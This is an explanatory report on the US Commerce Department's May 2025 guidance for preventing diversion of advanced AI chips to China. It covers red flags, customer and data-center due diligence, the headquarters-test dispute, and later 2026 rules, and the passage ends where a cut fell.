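# The US Commerce Department's May 2025 guidance on preventing diversion of advanced AI chips

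## What the guidance is and why it appeared when the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on commercial and dual-use goods for the US Commerce Department, published the five-page *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It concerns the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, and BIS had identified schemes to evade the restriction, many of them through third countries. This is called diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the one declared or allowed.

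The guidance addresses everyone who sells these chips or passes them on, including American exporters, foreign distributors, and data-center operators who rent out computing power. BIS asks them to look for eleven red flags (facts about a transaction that suggest a violation), take seven due-diligence actions, and collect written assurances from customers and data centers. BIS wants American customers checked as closely as foreign ones, since a chip can leave the country after a domestic sale.

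The guidance did not create new law. BIS suggested assurances that a company might add to its existing paperwork. The binding rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. They forbid a seller to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Sellers also may not "self-blind", in BIS's phrase, to avoid a license requirement.

BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule on the same day it issued the guidance. The rule, from the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licenses for these chips worldwide. Without it, much of the work of stopping diversion fell to the companies selling the chips.

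### How the EAR controls a chip

Whether a sale needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who the buyer is, and what the buyer will do with it.

Export controls start with the item, and every controlled product has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most powerful chips are in class 3A090.a, and computers and boards that contain them are in 4A090.a. Related ".z" classes cover products, such as servers, that would otherwise fall in a less restricted class. "Advanced chips" below means all of these. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

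The EAR sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D lists countries of concern, with a column for each reason: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for a US arms embargo. China is in all three. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately and treat it the same way.

An item's end use or end user can trigger a license requirement even when the item itself and its destination would not. These catch-all controls apply when the seller has "knowledge" that, for example, the item will help build weapons of mass destruction or serve a foreign military-intelligence body. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a seller's deliberate disregard of facts.

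The controls also apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Shipping it from one foreign country to another (a reexport) can require a license, and so can changing its user or use within a single country (an in-country transfer). The EAR also covers chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology or equipment, which is how American rules apply to processors made in Taiwan.

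BIS first restricted advanced chips in October 2022 because, it said, China was using them for military planning, electronic warfare and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. A year later it issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. That rule kept the China-wide license requirement and covered more products and countries, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

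The country extension covered destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5, except those also in the friendlier groups A:5 or A:6. Mackenzie Hawkins, in Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026), put the number at 45, including China and most of the Middle East. The same rule introduced the headquarters test, under which a seller needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips go. From November 2023, then, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a license to buy advanced chips, while a Malaysian-owned company there did not.

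### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later. The rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to any end user in any destination, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In practice, the restrictions would have varied by the buyer's country. The rule exempted 18 allies, capped imports for about 120 countries, and barred them for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

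BIS explained in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that officials would start from a presumption of approval for the capped countries and switch to a policy of denial once a country had used up its allocation. Large data-center operators could apply for a standing authorization instead. A company with the "universal" version could build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. The rule also introduced the first controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

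One exception in the rule would have let buyers in allied countries receive chips without a license if they signed a certificate, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The buyer would have promised not to transfer the chips for a prohibited end use or to a prohibited end user, not to send them to a company headquartered outside the listed allied countries without BIS's approval, and not to rent them to such a company for training a model whose weights the rule controlled. The seller would have had to file the certificate with BIS once the buyer's orders reached 253 million TPP. A separate exception would have allowed small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer.

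The AI Diffusion Rule also added red flag 28 to the EAR's standing list, for companies that rent out computing power, known as infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers. If a provider was going to help train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the allied list, BIS saw a substantial risk that the finished weights would be exported to a country for which a license was required. The provider was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and then apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. The May 2025 guidance also has a red flag for IaaS providers, but it concerns users headquartered in China rather than in any country outside the allied list.

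Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

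The Biden officials had presented the rule partly as a measure against smuggling. Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, said it countered "serious circumvention". So the new administration was removing an anti-diversion measure, whatever else it was removing, and its press release listed three guidance documents as steps to strengthen controls on chips overseas. The industry guidance was one. The others came out the same day:

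- *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies anywhere in the world against using advanced Chinese chips, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that such chips had probably been made in breach of the EAR, and General Prohibition 10 bars people from buying, using or servicing an item when they know of a violation connected with it.
- *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out when supplying chips or services for AI training on behalf of Chinese companies could need a license under the catch-all controls.

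### What the withdrawal left

With the worldwide requirement gone, BIS went back to the 2023 list of destinations. The guidance reflects this in its ninth red flag, a purchaser's address in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 (excluding A:5 and A:6). BIS describes these as places where a license is required "and the compliance date for that license requirement has already passed". That last condition seems chosen to exclude the Diffusion Rule, whose compliance date was still two days away.

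Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on that list. None of the three is in Group D in the November 2024 version of the EAR's table of country groups, Supplement No. 1 to Part 740. Malaysia and Thailand are only in Group B, a long list that also includes Germany and Japan. Singapore is in both Group B and Group A:6. In a 2026 version, the United Arab Emirates is no longer in Group D, but the three Southeast Asian countries are in the same groups as before.

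The position of a buyer in Malaysia therefore changed as follows.

| Period | Buyer with no parent in D:5 or Macau | Buyer with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 to May 2025 | No license needed for the destination | License needed |
| AI Diffusion Rule as written (due 15 May 2025, not enforced) | License needed unless an exception or authorization applied | License needed |
| May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | No license needed for the destination | License needed according to BIS; others disputed this until 31 May 2026 |
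| From 19 November 2026 | License needed, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies | License needed |

For eighteen months, then, a distributor could sell racks of advanced servers to a Malaysian-owned data center without seeking US government approval, so long as it had no knowledge of a forbidden end use or an onward shipment. The catch-all controls still applied, but they depend on the seller's knowledge, which depends largely on what it asks. BIS seems to have had such sales in mind, because it directed the due-diligence actions especially at customers outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports. None of the three countries is in that group.

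The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued in a June 2026 policy brief that the new guidance was less effective because it lacked binding restrictions. That seems right up to a point, since a license requirement makes an official review the order before the goods move, which voluntary checks don't. But a false application can mislead an official much as a false end-user statement can mislead a seller, so a license requirement alone would not have solved the problem.

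### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

A year after the announcement, officials in Washington were arguing about whether the license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company had been in force, even though that requirement was supposed to be settled.

The trouble came from where the headquarters test sat in the regulations. In 2023 BIS had written it as an end-user control, in section 744.23. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not say whether the headquarters test still applied to those chips. A lawyer could argue that the test was suspended along with the worldwide requirement, and that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore buy the chips without a license.

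An anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, titled "The floodgates have quietly opened," made this argument and circulated quickly through the government. On Sunday, 31 May, BIS responded with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS had been asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied to these companies outside the listed countries, and it wrote that "the answer is yes." It reasoned that the policy of non-enforcement had never covered the headquarters test because the test was older than the Diffusion Rule.

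The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), said the statement resolved an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Administration officials disagreed about whether the ambiguity had existed. An unnamed BIS official told Hawkins that there had never been a loophole and that any company shipping to Chinese firms without a license had broken the law. Other officials believed such shipments had been legal until that Sunday.

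Both sides could have cited the May 2025 guidance. In it, BIS treats a seller's inability to find out where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered as a red flag, which suggests that the location has legal consequences. But the paragraph on what sellers should notify customers about mentions only the license requirement for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, not the headquarters test. A distributor in Singapore reading that paragraph could reasonably have missed the test.

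The number of chips that went to Chinese subsidiaries that year is unknown. *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (Reuters, 2026) quoted a chip-industry source who guessed hundreds of thousands, but one anonymous estimate is weak support for a number that large. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale. Hawkins reported a few days later that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened, and that some firms had kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to the Chinese company Alibaba in Malaysia. Nvidia itself needed a license for these sales under a separate requirement that the Commerce Department had imposed by letter. Any gap in the rules would have been open to the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, and Nvidia maintained that its partners had never acted as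 though one existed.

BIS allowed bona fide data-center operators to keep using and servicing the equipment they already had "until further notice".

### The formal end of the rule

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations all this time, and its replacement was slow to come. In July 2025 Semafor was already reporting, in *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, that there might not be one. According to Hawkins, the administration twice drafted rules that would have made the argument about subsidiaries obsolete, but issued neither.

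*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, finally removed the Diffusion Rule's text. In it, BIS states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". This is hard to reconcile with the May 2026 statement, which based the headquarters test on a paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten, unless one accepts BIS's view that the test was never really part of that rule. The inconsistency no longer matters much for future sales, since the November rule restates the test as an existing requirement.

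BIS kept parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). It retained the license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips, but removed the control on model weights and several of the other license exceptions. The law firm also read the new rule as restoring the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS added five countries where it saw a higher than normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

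## How to screen a buyer and a data center

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the standing "Know Your Customer" advice in the EAR, a company that has seen no red flags can rely on what a customer tells it about the end use, end user and destination, unless a rule expressly requires it to check. If the company sees a red flag, it has a duty to inquire.

For advanced chips, BIS also wrote that companies "should" take the seven due-diligence actions for new customers and when evaluating IaaS providers, without telling them to wait for a red flag. Crowell & Moring, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), read this as an expectation that applies whether or not a red flag is present.

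A seller would probably begin with the buyer, since company records and a web search are cheap, and come to the data center later.

### Who the buyer is

One red flag is a customer, foreign or domestic, that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began. Another is a customer that had received some before then but whose purchases rose significantly afterwards. BIS did not explain its reasoning, but it is probably that Chinese demand continued after direct sales stopped, so a company that began buying after that date, or began buying much more, may be buying for someone in China.

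Many honest buyers also fit this description, because companies around the world started buying these chips for the first time after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Only a customer that bought before October 2022 and has not bought much more since would avoid both red flags, and there can't be many of those. Purchase history is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is also hard to establish, because a seller has records only of its own sales and has to ask the customer about the rest. It is more useful to ask what changed, since a university with a new research grant or a cloud company with signed contracts can show why it needs the chips now.

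BIS's first due-diligence action is to check whether the customer was incorporated after October 2022. A company that young may exist only to buy chips for somebody else, or it may be a start-up. A company founded in 2023 cannot have bought anything in 2021, so a seller shouldn't count its age and its missing purchase history as two separate grounds for suspicion. Better evidence comes from outside the company's own paperwork, such as its investors, employees, premises, or a bank that has lent it money. Two older warning signs in the EAR are also relevant: a customer with little or no business background, and one willing to pay cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance.

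BIS treats it as a red flag if the buyer or the company receiving the goods has little or no online presence, or if the English and non-English versions of its website differ in a suspicious way. Comparing the versions requires someone who reads the other language. A small firm with a few corporate clients may not need much of a website, and translations go out of date. But if the two versions give different owners, addresses or lines of business, the customer ought to explain why.

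Three red flags concern addresses:

- The customer has a residential address and names no other place where it will use the chips. This counts only if the order is too large for personal use. Founders do register companies at home, and a confirmed data-center address would settle the matter.
- The supposed end user has no premises of its own, only a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. Many legitimate firms are registered at such addresses, so the seller needs to find out where the staff work.
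- The customer shares an address, or nearly shares one, with a party on the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties. A listed company may have started again under a new name. Or the address may be an office tower with hundreds of tenants, in which case suite numbers, directors and telephone numbers should tell the two apart.

BIS's standing list of warning signs in the EAR also includes new customers that share senior managers with a company on its Entity List (foreign parties subject to special license requirements), particularly if the seller used to supply the listed company with the same product. An address search would miss this connection.

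The most important check is the second due-diligence action, which is to find out whether any party is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or has an ultimate parent there. It is a red flag if the seller cannot determine this, or if the customer refuses to say or answers incompletely. The seller would get the shareholder register, trace each corporate shareholder to its ultimate owner, and compare the result with what the customer has stated. An investment fund may have good reasons to keep its investors confidential, but the seller still wouldn't know where the parent company is, and under the headquarters test that location can determine whether the sale needs a license.

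The guidance sets no percentage threshold for minority shareholders, so a seller must decide for itself how to treat a 20% Chinese stake, for example. BIS's November 2026 rule is broader and requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A separate rule would require sellers who know that a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List to determine the size of that owner's stake, but BIS has suspended it through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

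### Where the goods go

The third action is to evaluate the end user and the end use, and above all whether the order suits the customer's business. BIS has long used the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A mismatch is less obvious with AI chips because banks, hospitals and retailers all have uses for them, so the quantity ordered is often a better clue than the type of business.

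An unknown delivery or installation address is a red flag. The buyer may be leaving it blank because the chips are going to somebody else. It may also have ordered early and still be negotiating with data centers, or be a distributor buying for stock. If the buyer is still negotiating, the seller can hold the shipment until the buyer has signed for a site. A distributor is harder to screen because it may not have an end user yet. BIS suggests asking whether the customer will use the goods, keep them in stock or resell them, how likely the customer is to reexport the stock, and who the next customer is, if there is one.

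BIS is suspicious when the shipping documents name an ultimate consignee that has no obvious need for large numbers of AI chips, such as a bank, mail center, freight forwarder, logistics company or retailer outside electronics. *General instructions for license applications* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) defines an ultimate consignee as the party abroad that receives the goods, and excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. A forwarder should be listed as an intermediate consignee, so naming one as the ultimate consignee may be a clerical mistake or may conceal the real recipient. Either way, the seller should get the recipient's name and put that company through the same checks as the buyer. A bank might be involved innocently, for example by financing the servers under a lease.

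A purchaser's address in a country on the 2023 license list is a different kind of red flag because it doesn't necessarily suggest dishonesty. It applies to a hospital in one of these countries as much as to a smuggler. Because it depends on the purchaser's address, it also applies to a company in a listed country that wants its servers delivered elsewhere.

Some older warning signs also help a seller judge where the servers will end up, including vague delivery dates, an abnormal shipping route and a customer who declines routine installation or maintenance. A buyer who declines this help with complicated AI servers may not want the seller's staff to see where they are, though a company with its own engineers may not need the help.

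### Whether the data center can run the servers, and for whom

BIS counts it as a red flag if the data center does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers. Servers that cannot run at the declared site are probably going to another one. But the building may just be unfinished or waiting for a larger grid connection. In that case, a seller could ask for the electricity contract and the construction schedule, and deliver in stages as capacity becomes available.

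This is one of the easier claims to test, because manufacturers publish data sheets. According to Nvidia, its DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, uses up to 10.2 kilowatts, weighs up to 130 kilograms and needs air between 5 and 30 degrees Celsius. *DGX SuperPOD Data Center Design* (Nvidia, 2023) gives guidelines for selecting or configuring a data center for large clusters of these servers. A seller without its own engineers could use it to work out what to ask.

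The seventh action is to evaluate whether a data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Ten megawatts can power about 980 eight-H100 servers at 10.2 kilowatts each, or about 7,800 chips. BIS thinks data centers of this size merit additional scrutiny because they could give companies from countries of concern access to large numbers of chips for training AI models. It did not say what the scrutiny should consist of, and it did not exempt smaller sites from the other checks. The threshold applies to the data center, whatever the size of the order, so ten servers going into a 50-megawatt data center would call for the extra scrutiny even if the buyer rents only one room there.

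The last red flag is an IaaS provider that does not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A Chinese company can use the chips over the internet while they stay where the seller sent them, and checking addresses or power would not reveal this. A provider may hesitate for ordinary reasons. Its contracts may forbid it to name customers, though it could still state where they are headquartered. If it has no customers yet, it can only promise to screen them.

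A provider could lawfully and openly serve Chinese customers in 2025. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The red flag was a reason to ask what those customers were doing with the chips, because the catch-all controls could still apply.

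BIS worded the question about users in two ways, and a seller would do well to ask both. The red flag covers any use, but only by users headquartered in China. BIS's suggested written attestation for IaaS providers covers only the training of AI models, but applies to customers from every D:5 country and Macau. A provider that rents servers to a Chinese retailer to run a finished chatbot could honestly sign the attestation and still raise the red flag. A provider that trains models for a Russian company could honestly give the assurance about China, but could not honestly sign the attestation.

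BIS has since made a similar check a condition of licenses for some chips going to China itself. Under a 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the company receiving the chips must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

### The paperwork

The remaining actions produce documents. BIS says companies "should" notify customers, seek a certification and request an attestation from the data center. It uses the weaker term "best practice" for site visits and most of the details in the certification.

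| Document | What companies "should" do | What BIS calls best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the customer | Say, before doing business, that the goods are subject to the EAR and need a license for D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations (except those in A:5 or A:6) | – |
| End-user certification | Get details of all the parties, the end user and the intended end use, with a promise not to export or transfer the chips for restricted military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction | Add the contents listed below |
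| Data center's attestation | Get written confirmation that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the site can run that type of server | Visit the site, or send an independent certified auditor |
| IaaS provider's attestation | – | Get a statement that it is not giving companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to advanced chips for training AI models |

The notice makes it harder for a customer to claim ignorance after sending the chips on. A seller that still uses the 2025 wording should add the headquarters test and the five countries from the November 2026 rule.

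For the certification, BIS suggests these contents:

- the customer's full name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the transaction, with a copy of the business license if the customer is new
- what the customer will do with the goods: use them, stock them, resell them, rent out computing power or something else
- the end user's name and address, if the customer is not the end user
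- the delivery and installation addresses
- where the customer and the end user, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered
- a list of the items with their ECCNs
- a promise to comply with the EAR and to pass its requirements on to later buyers
- the name, title, telephone number, email address and signature of the person certifying, with the date.

BIS also wants someone to check the completed form for omissions and errors, such as a telephone number from a different country than the supposed end user's. A customer's unwillingness to attest to something may itself be a red flag.

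The data center's attestation is valuable because it can come from somebody other than the buyer. Many cloud companies rent space in a building that another firm operates, and that firm can tell the seller whether it has heard of the customer. When the buyer owns the building, the attestation comes from the buyer too, so an independent auditor becomes more useful. Under BIS's wording, the data center confirms that it can run the type of server but need not say how many, so a seller should put the number in the request.

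An inspector can check the power and cooling before delivery, but can confirm that the servers arrived only by visiting after installation. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, Morrison Foerster says companies should "strongly consider" adding site visits or auditors to their compliance programs, along with ownership checks and detailed certifications. That seems sensible for large orders, but for a few servers going to a well-known university, a visit would probably cost more than it is worth.

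### An invented order

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company founded in 2023 orders 128 servers with eight H100 chips each, or 1,024 chips in all, and plans to rent out the computing power. The data center that will house the servers attests that it has 3 megawatts available.

The company bought no advanced chips before October 2022, which is one red flag. Its age explains this, but BIS also tells sellers to consider a buyer's age, so the seller needs some evidence that the business is real. The company's Malaysian address is not a red flag because Malaysia is not on the 2023 list, but the sale has needed a license since 19 November 2026.

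Power is simple to check. At 10.2 kilowatts each, 128 servers draw at most about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. If cooling and other equipment used as much again, the total would be 2.6 megawatts, still within the 3 megawatts that the data center attests to. Cooling should be asked about separately, because Nvidia gives a heat output equivalent to about 11.3 kilowatts per server, slightly above the electrical maximum, and outdoor temperatures in Malaysia often exceed the servers' limit of 30 degrees. The floor has to carry nearly 17 tonnes of servers. At four servers to a rack, there would be 32 racks drawing about 41 kilowatts each, far more than a rack of ordinary office servers needs, so a site with enough total power might still be unable to deliver enough to each rack.

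If the site passes, the attestation shows that the servers could run there. The site is also well below 10 megawatts, provided that the 3 megawatts are for the whole data center and not one hall in a larger one. The decision now depends on who controls the company and who will use the chips, which the attestation does not show.

| Question | An answer that would clear it | An answer that would not |
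|---|---|---|
| Why are there no earlier purchases? | The company was founded in 2023 and can show its funding, staff and customer contracts | It has no staff or customers and will not say who is paying |
| Who owns it? | The shareholder register leads to Malaysian founders, with no parent company above them | The parent is in Shenzhen, or a holding company refuses to name its owners |
| Where will the servers go? | To a named hall, and the data center confirms the lease | To a freight forwarder's warehouse until the company finds a site |
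| Who will use them? | Malaysian banks and universities, and the company checks where every new customer's ultimate parent is headquartered | The main user belongs to a Chinese group, or the company says it cannot tell |

These answers resolve the red flags, but they don't remove the license requirement. An answer in the right-hand column can still be honest. For example, a company that freely discloses its parent in Shenzhen has removed the uncertainty about its headquarters, and the seller knows that the headquarters test applies.

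Users can be harder to judge than owners. A cloud company's largest customer might be a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing, and if the cloud company checked only the billing address, it may believe it has no Chinese users. The seller should ask it to trace the parent of each large customer, and then ask what the Beijing group's subsidiary wants the servers for and how many it will use. The number of servers has mattered more since November 2026, when, as Morrison Foerster explained, BIS set a threshold of 12 million TPP for computing power supplied to such companies. If the cloud company will not answer, the red flag remains, however good its data center is.

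## When a warning sign means the sale must stop or needs a license

A red flag alone does not make a sale illegal. But the customer's answers to the seller's questions, or its failure to answer, become part of what the seller knows. BIS applies the same knowledge standard to the catch-all controls and to the ban on going ahead despite a known violation.

A seller that knows its chips will serve a restricted end use needs a license, but one that knows the buyer plans to smuggle the chips to China must stop the sale, because a license for the declared buyer would not cover the shipment to China. Repeating the buyer's story in a license application would make matters worse, since BIS also forbids misrepresenting or concealing material facts there.

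### When doubt becomes knowledge

The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) thought that everything BIS published on 13 May 2025 depended on the "high probability" part of the EAR's definition of knowledge. The definition gives no percentage, so whether an unresolved red flag counts as knowledge depends on how strongly it suggests a violation and what else the seller has seen.

The hypothetical Malaysian cloud company wants 128 servers. If its only oddity is a poor website, and it produces customer contracts and a lease when asked, the seller can record the answers and go ahead with the sale. If it refuses to name its owners and wants the servers sent to a freight forwarder's warehouse, shipping before those questions are resolved is dangerous. Neither fact proves diversion, but BIS could argue that the seller knew diversion was highly probable. The seller can instead drop the sale, or give BIS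 all the facts in a license application and wait for a decision.

A company cannot avoid having to stop a sale or get a license by asking fewer questions. In its standing advice, BIS tells companies not to "cut off the flow of information" that reaches them. A sales manager who tells staff never to ask about a customer's owners is self-blinding, as is a distributor who stops reading a customer's emails once one of them mentions Shenzhen.

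It is less clear what happens to a seller that never thought to ask. Before May 2025, a small distributor might have argued that it had no reason to look into a data center's power supply, but that argument is weaker now that BIS has published the question. Although the guidance is advice, a company that ignored it will find it harder to plead ignorance later, and this may be the guidance's main legal effect. Hughes Hubbard expected this, and told chip companies that BIS was preparing for enforcement cases based on "high probability". The firm also predicted that suppliers would ask foreign data centers for more information than the suppliers' own knowledge required, because they would worry about how American officials might later judge the same facts. It called these judgments "inherently subjective".

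Lawyers had already been working out how to comply with the standard in trade with Russia. A 2024 post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog argued that companies would be prosecuted for proceeding despite a high probability of evasion, but not for honest mistakes in classifying a product. It advised companies to concentrate on their largest risks, since scrutinizing every counterparty equally wastes effort on those that pose little danger. For a chip seller, that means spending more time on a new company ordering a thousand chips than on a university ordering eight.

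### Penalties and the Entity List

As Congress passed it in 2018, the Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a willful violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties and revoke a company's export privileges, which could put an electronics distributor out of business.

Civil penalties can be very large. In April 2023, BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million for dealing with Huawei, the agency's largest penalty up to then, according to Fenwick's *BIS Report Highlights Increased U.S. Export Controls Enforcement*. Two years later, Reuters reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over products that reached a Chinese company on the Entity List, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*.

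BIS also warned in the guidance that it may add a foreign party to the Entity List for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Its example was training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau when the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If BIS listed a data-center operator, suppliers would need licenses to sell it more American chips. This could hurt an operator whose business is renting out those chips more than a fine would.

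### The AI-training policy

That warning belongs to a policy on AI training that BIS included in the guidance and also published as a separate statement. By "training", BIS means feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimization algorithms improve its performance. The policy covers training for, or on behalf of, a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and three kinds of activity can trigger a license requirement:

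- **Supplying a provider.** A seller exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to a company, such as an IaaS provider, knowing that the company will use them for this training.
- **Changing the use of chips already delivered.** A provider that bought its servers for Malaysian banks may need a license to turn them over to a Chinese company's training run, since this is an in-country transfer even if the servers stay where they are.
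- **Support by a US person.** An American engineer who works for a foreign provider may need a license to help with such a project, even if the engineer never sells or ships a chip.

None of these requires a license unless the person also knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction, or a military-intelligence use or user. If a Beijing retailer rents servers in Malaysia to train a shopping assistant, the policy requires no license, even if the chip seller knows all about the arrangement. The seller does need a license if it knows that a Beijing company is training a model for a missile-design institute.

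Most cases would be harder than these. A general-purpose language model can answer customers' questions or summarize intercepted messages, and its owner may decide which after training. A seller might learn something from the customer's published research, its government contracts or an Entity List entry. A provider that knows a Chinese customer's name but cannot see what it is running would learn less.

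BIS wrote that access to advanced AI chips for training "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses, which is a weaker claim than saying those uses are highly probable. BIS was firmer about advanced Chinese chips in its earlier guidance on General Prohibition 10. As Hughes Hubbard pointed out, it asserted a "high probability" that their design and production had required a license. BIS did not assert that Chinese companies' AI models will probably serve the military. A seller supplying a provider with ordinary commercial customers in China could therefore reasonably have concluded in 2025 that the policy did not require a license, though it would have wanted to record its reasoning.

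### Why renting out computing power was not an export

BIS had to approach AI training through the sale of chips and the work of Americans because it had long held that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules. BIS (2009) explained this position in a January 2009 letter to a company that had asked whether the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer, so the service is not subject to the EAR. BIS also concluded that the provider is not the exporter if the customer exports data that the computers produce, and that the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

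Under the letter, a provider could still be exporting if it sent customers controlled software, or manuals that were not publicly available. US persons also still needed a license to perform any service they knew would directly assist with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The 2025 policy uses the same idea to determine when support from US persons requires a license.

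BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied this reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. BIS concluded that this use was not an export of software, even when a foreign government used restricted encryption software this way.

These answers made sense for a business that rented out spare computing capacity. They became a problem after October 2022, because a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one in another country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cautioned that the opinions addressed specific facts and were never meant as complete rules for the cloud. IAPS's research brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* said the chip controls did "not clearly reach" computing power rented remotely. Senator Dave McCormick took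 the stronger view that BIS had no authority to require a license for it.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS license remote access directly, but in March it was still in a Senate committee.

### Customer screening for chips sold to China

Three days after the House vote, BIS issued a rule that loosened the controls but turned some of the guidance's advice into conditions for a license. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS had presumed it would deny licenses to export these chips to China and Macau. Under the rule, it would judge applications case by case if the exporter met a list of conditions.

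Several of them resemble the checks of May 2025, with the difference that the exporter must submit the results to BIS:

- a description of how the recipient screens its customers, so that military users, weapons programs and restricted parties do not get remote access
- a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela
- confirmation that a recipient renting out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the license application did not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it
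- a description of physical security at the site.

The exporter must also have an independent American laboratory test each shipment, show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and limit the total computing power it sends to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to American users of the same product.

Under the guidance, a provider's inability to rule out Chinese users was a red flag. The January rule allows a provider in China to have Chinese users if the exporter names them. Requiring names seems more useful than relying on a general assurance, which gives BIS little to investigate, because BIS can check a name.

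The rule kept BIS's presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China, so a Chinese company could get a more favorable review for H200s in Shenzhen than for the same chips at its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

### The November 2026 license requirements

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 added two separate license requirements, and a seller has to check both.

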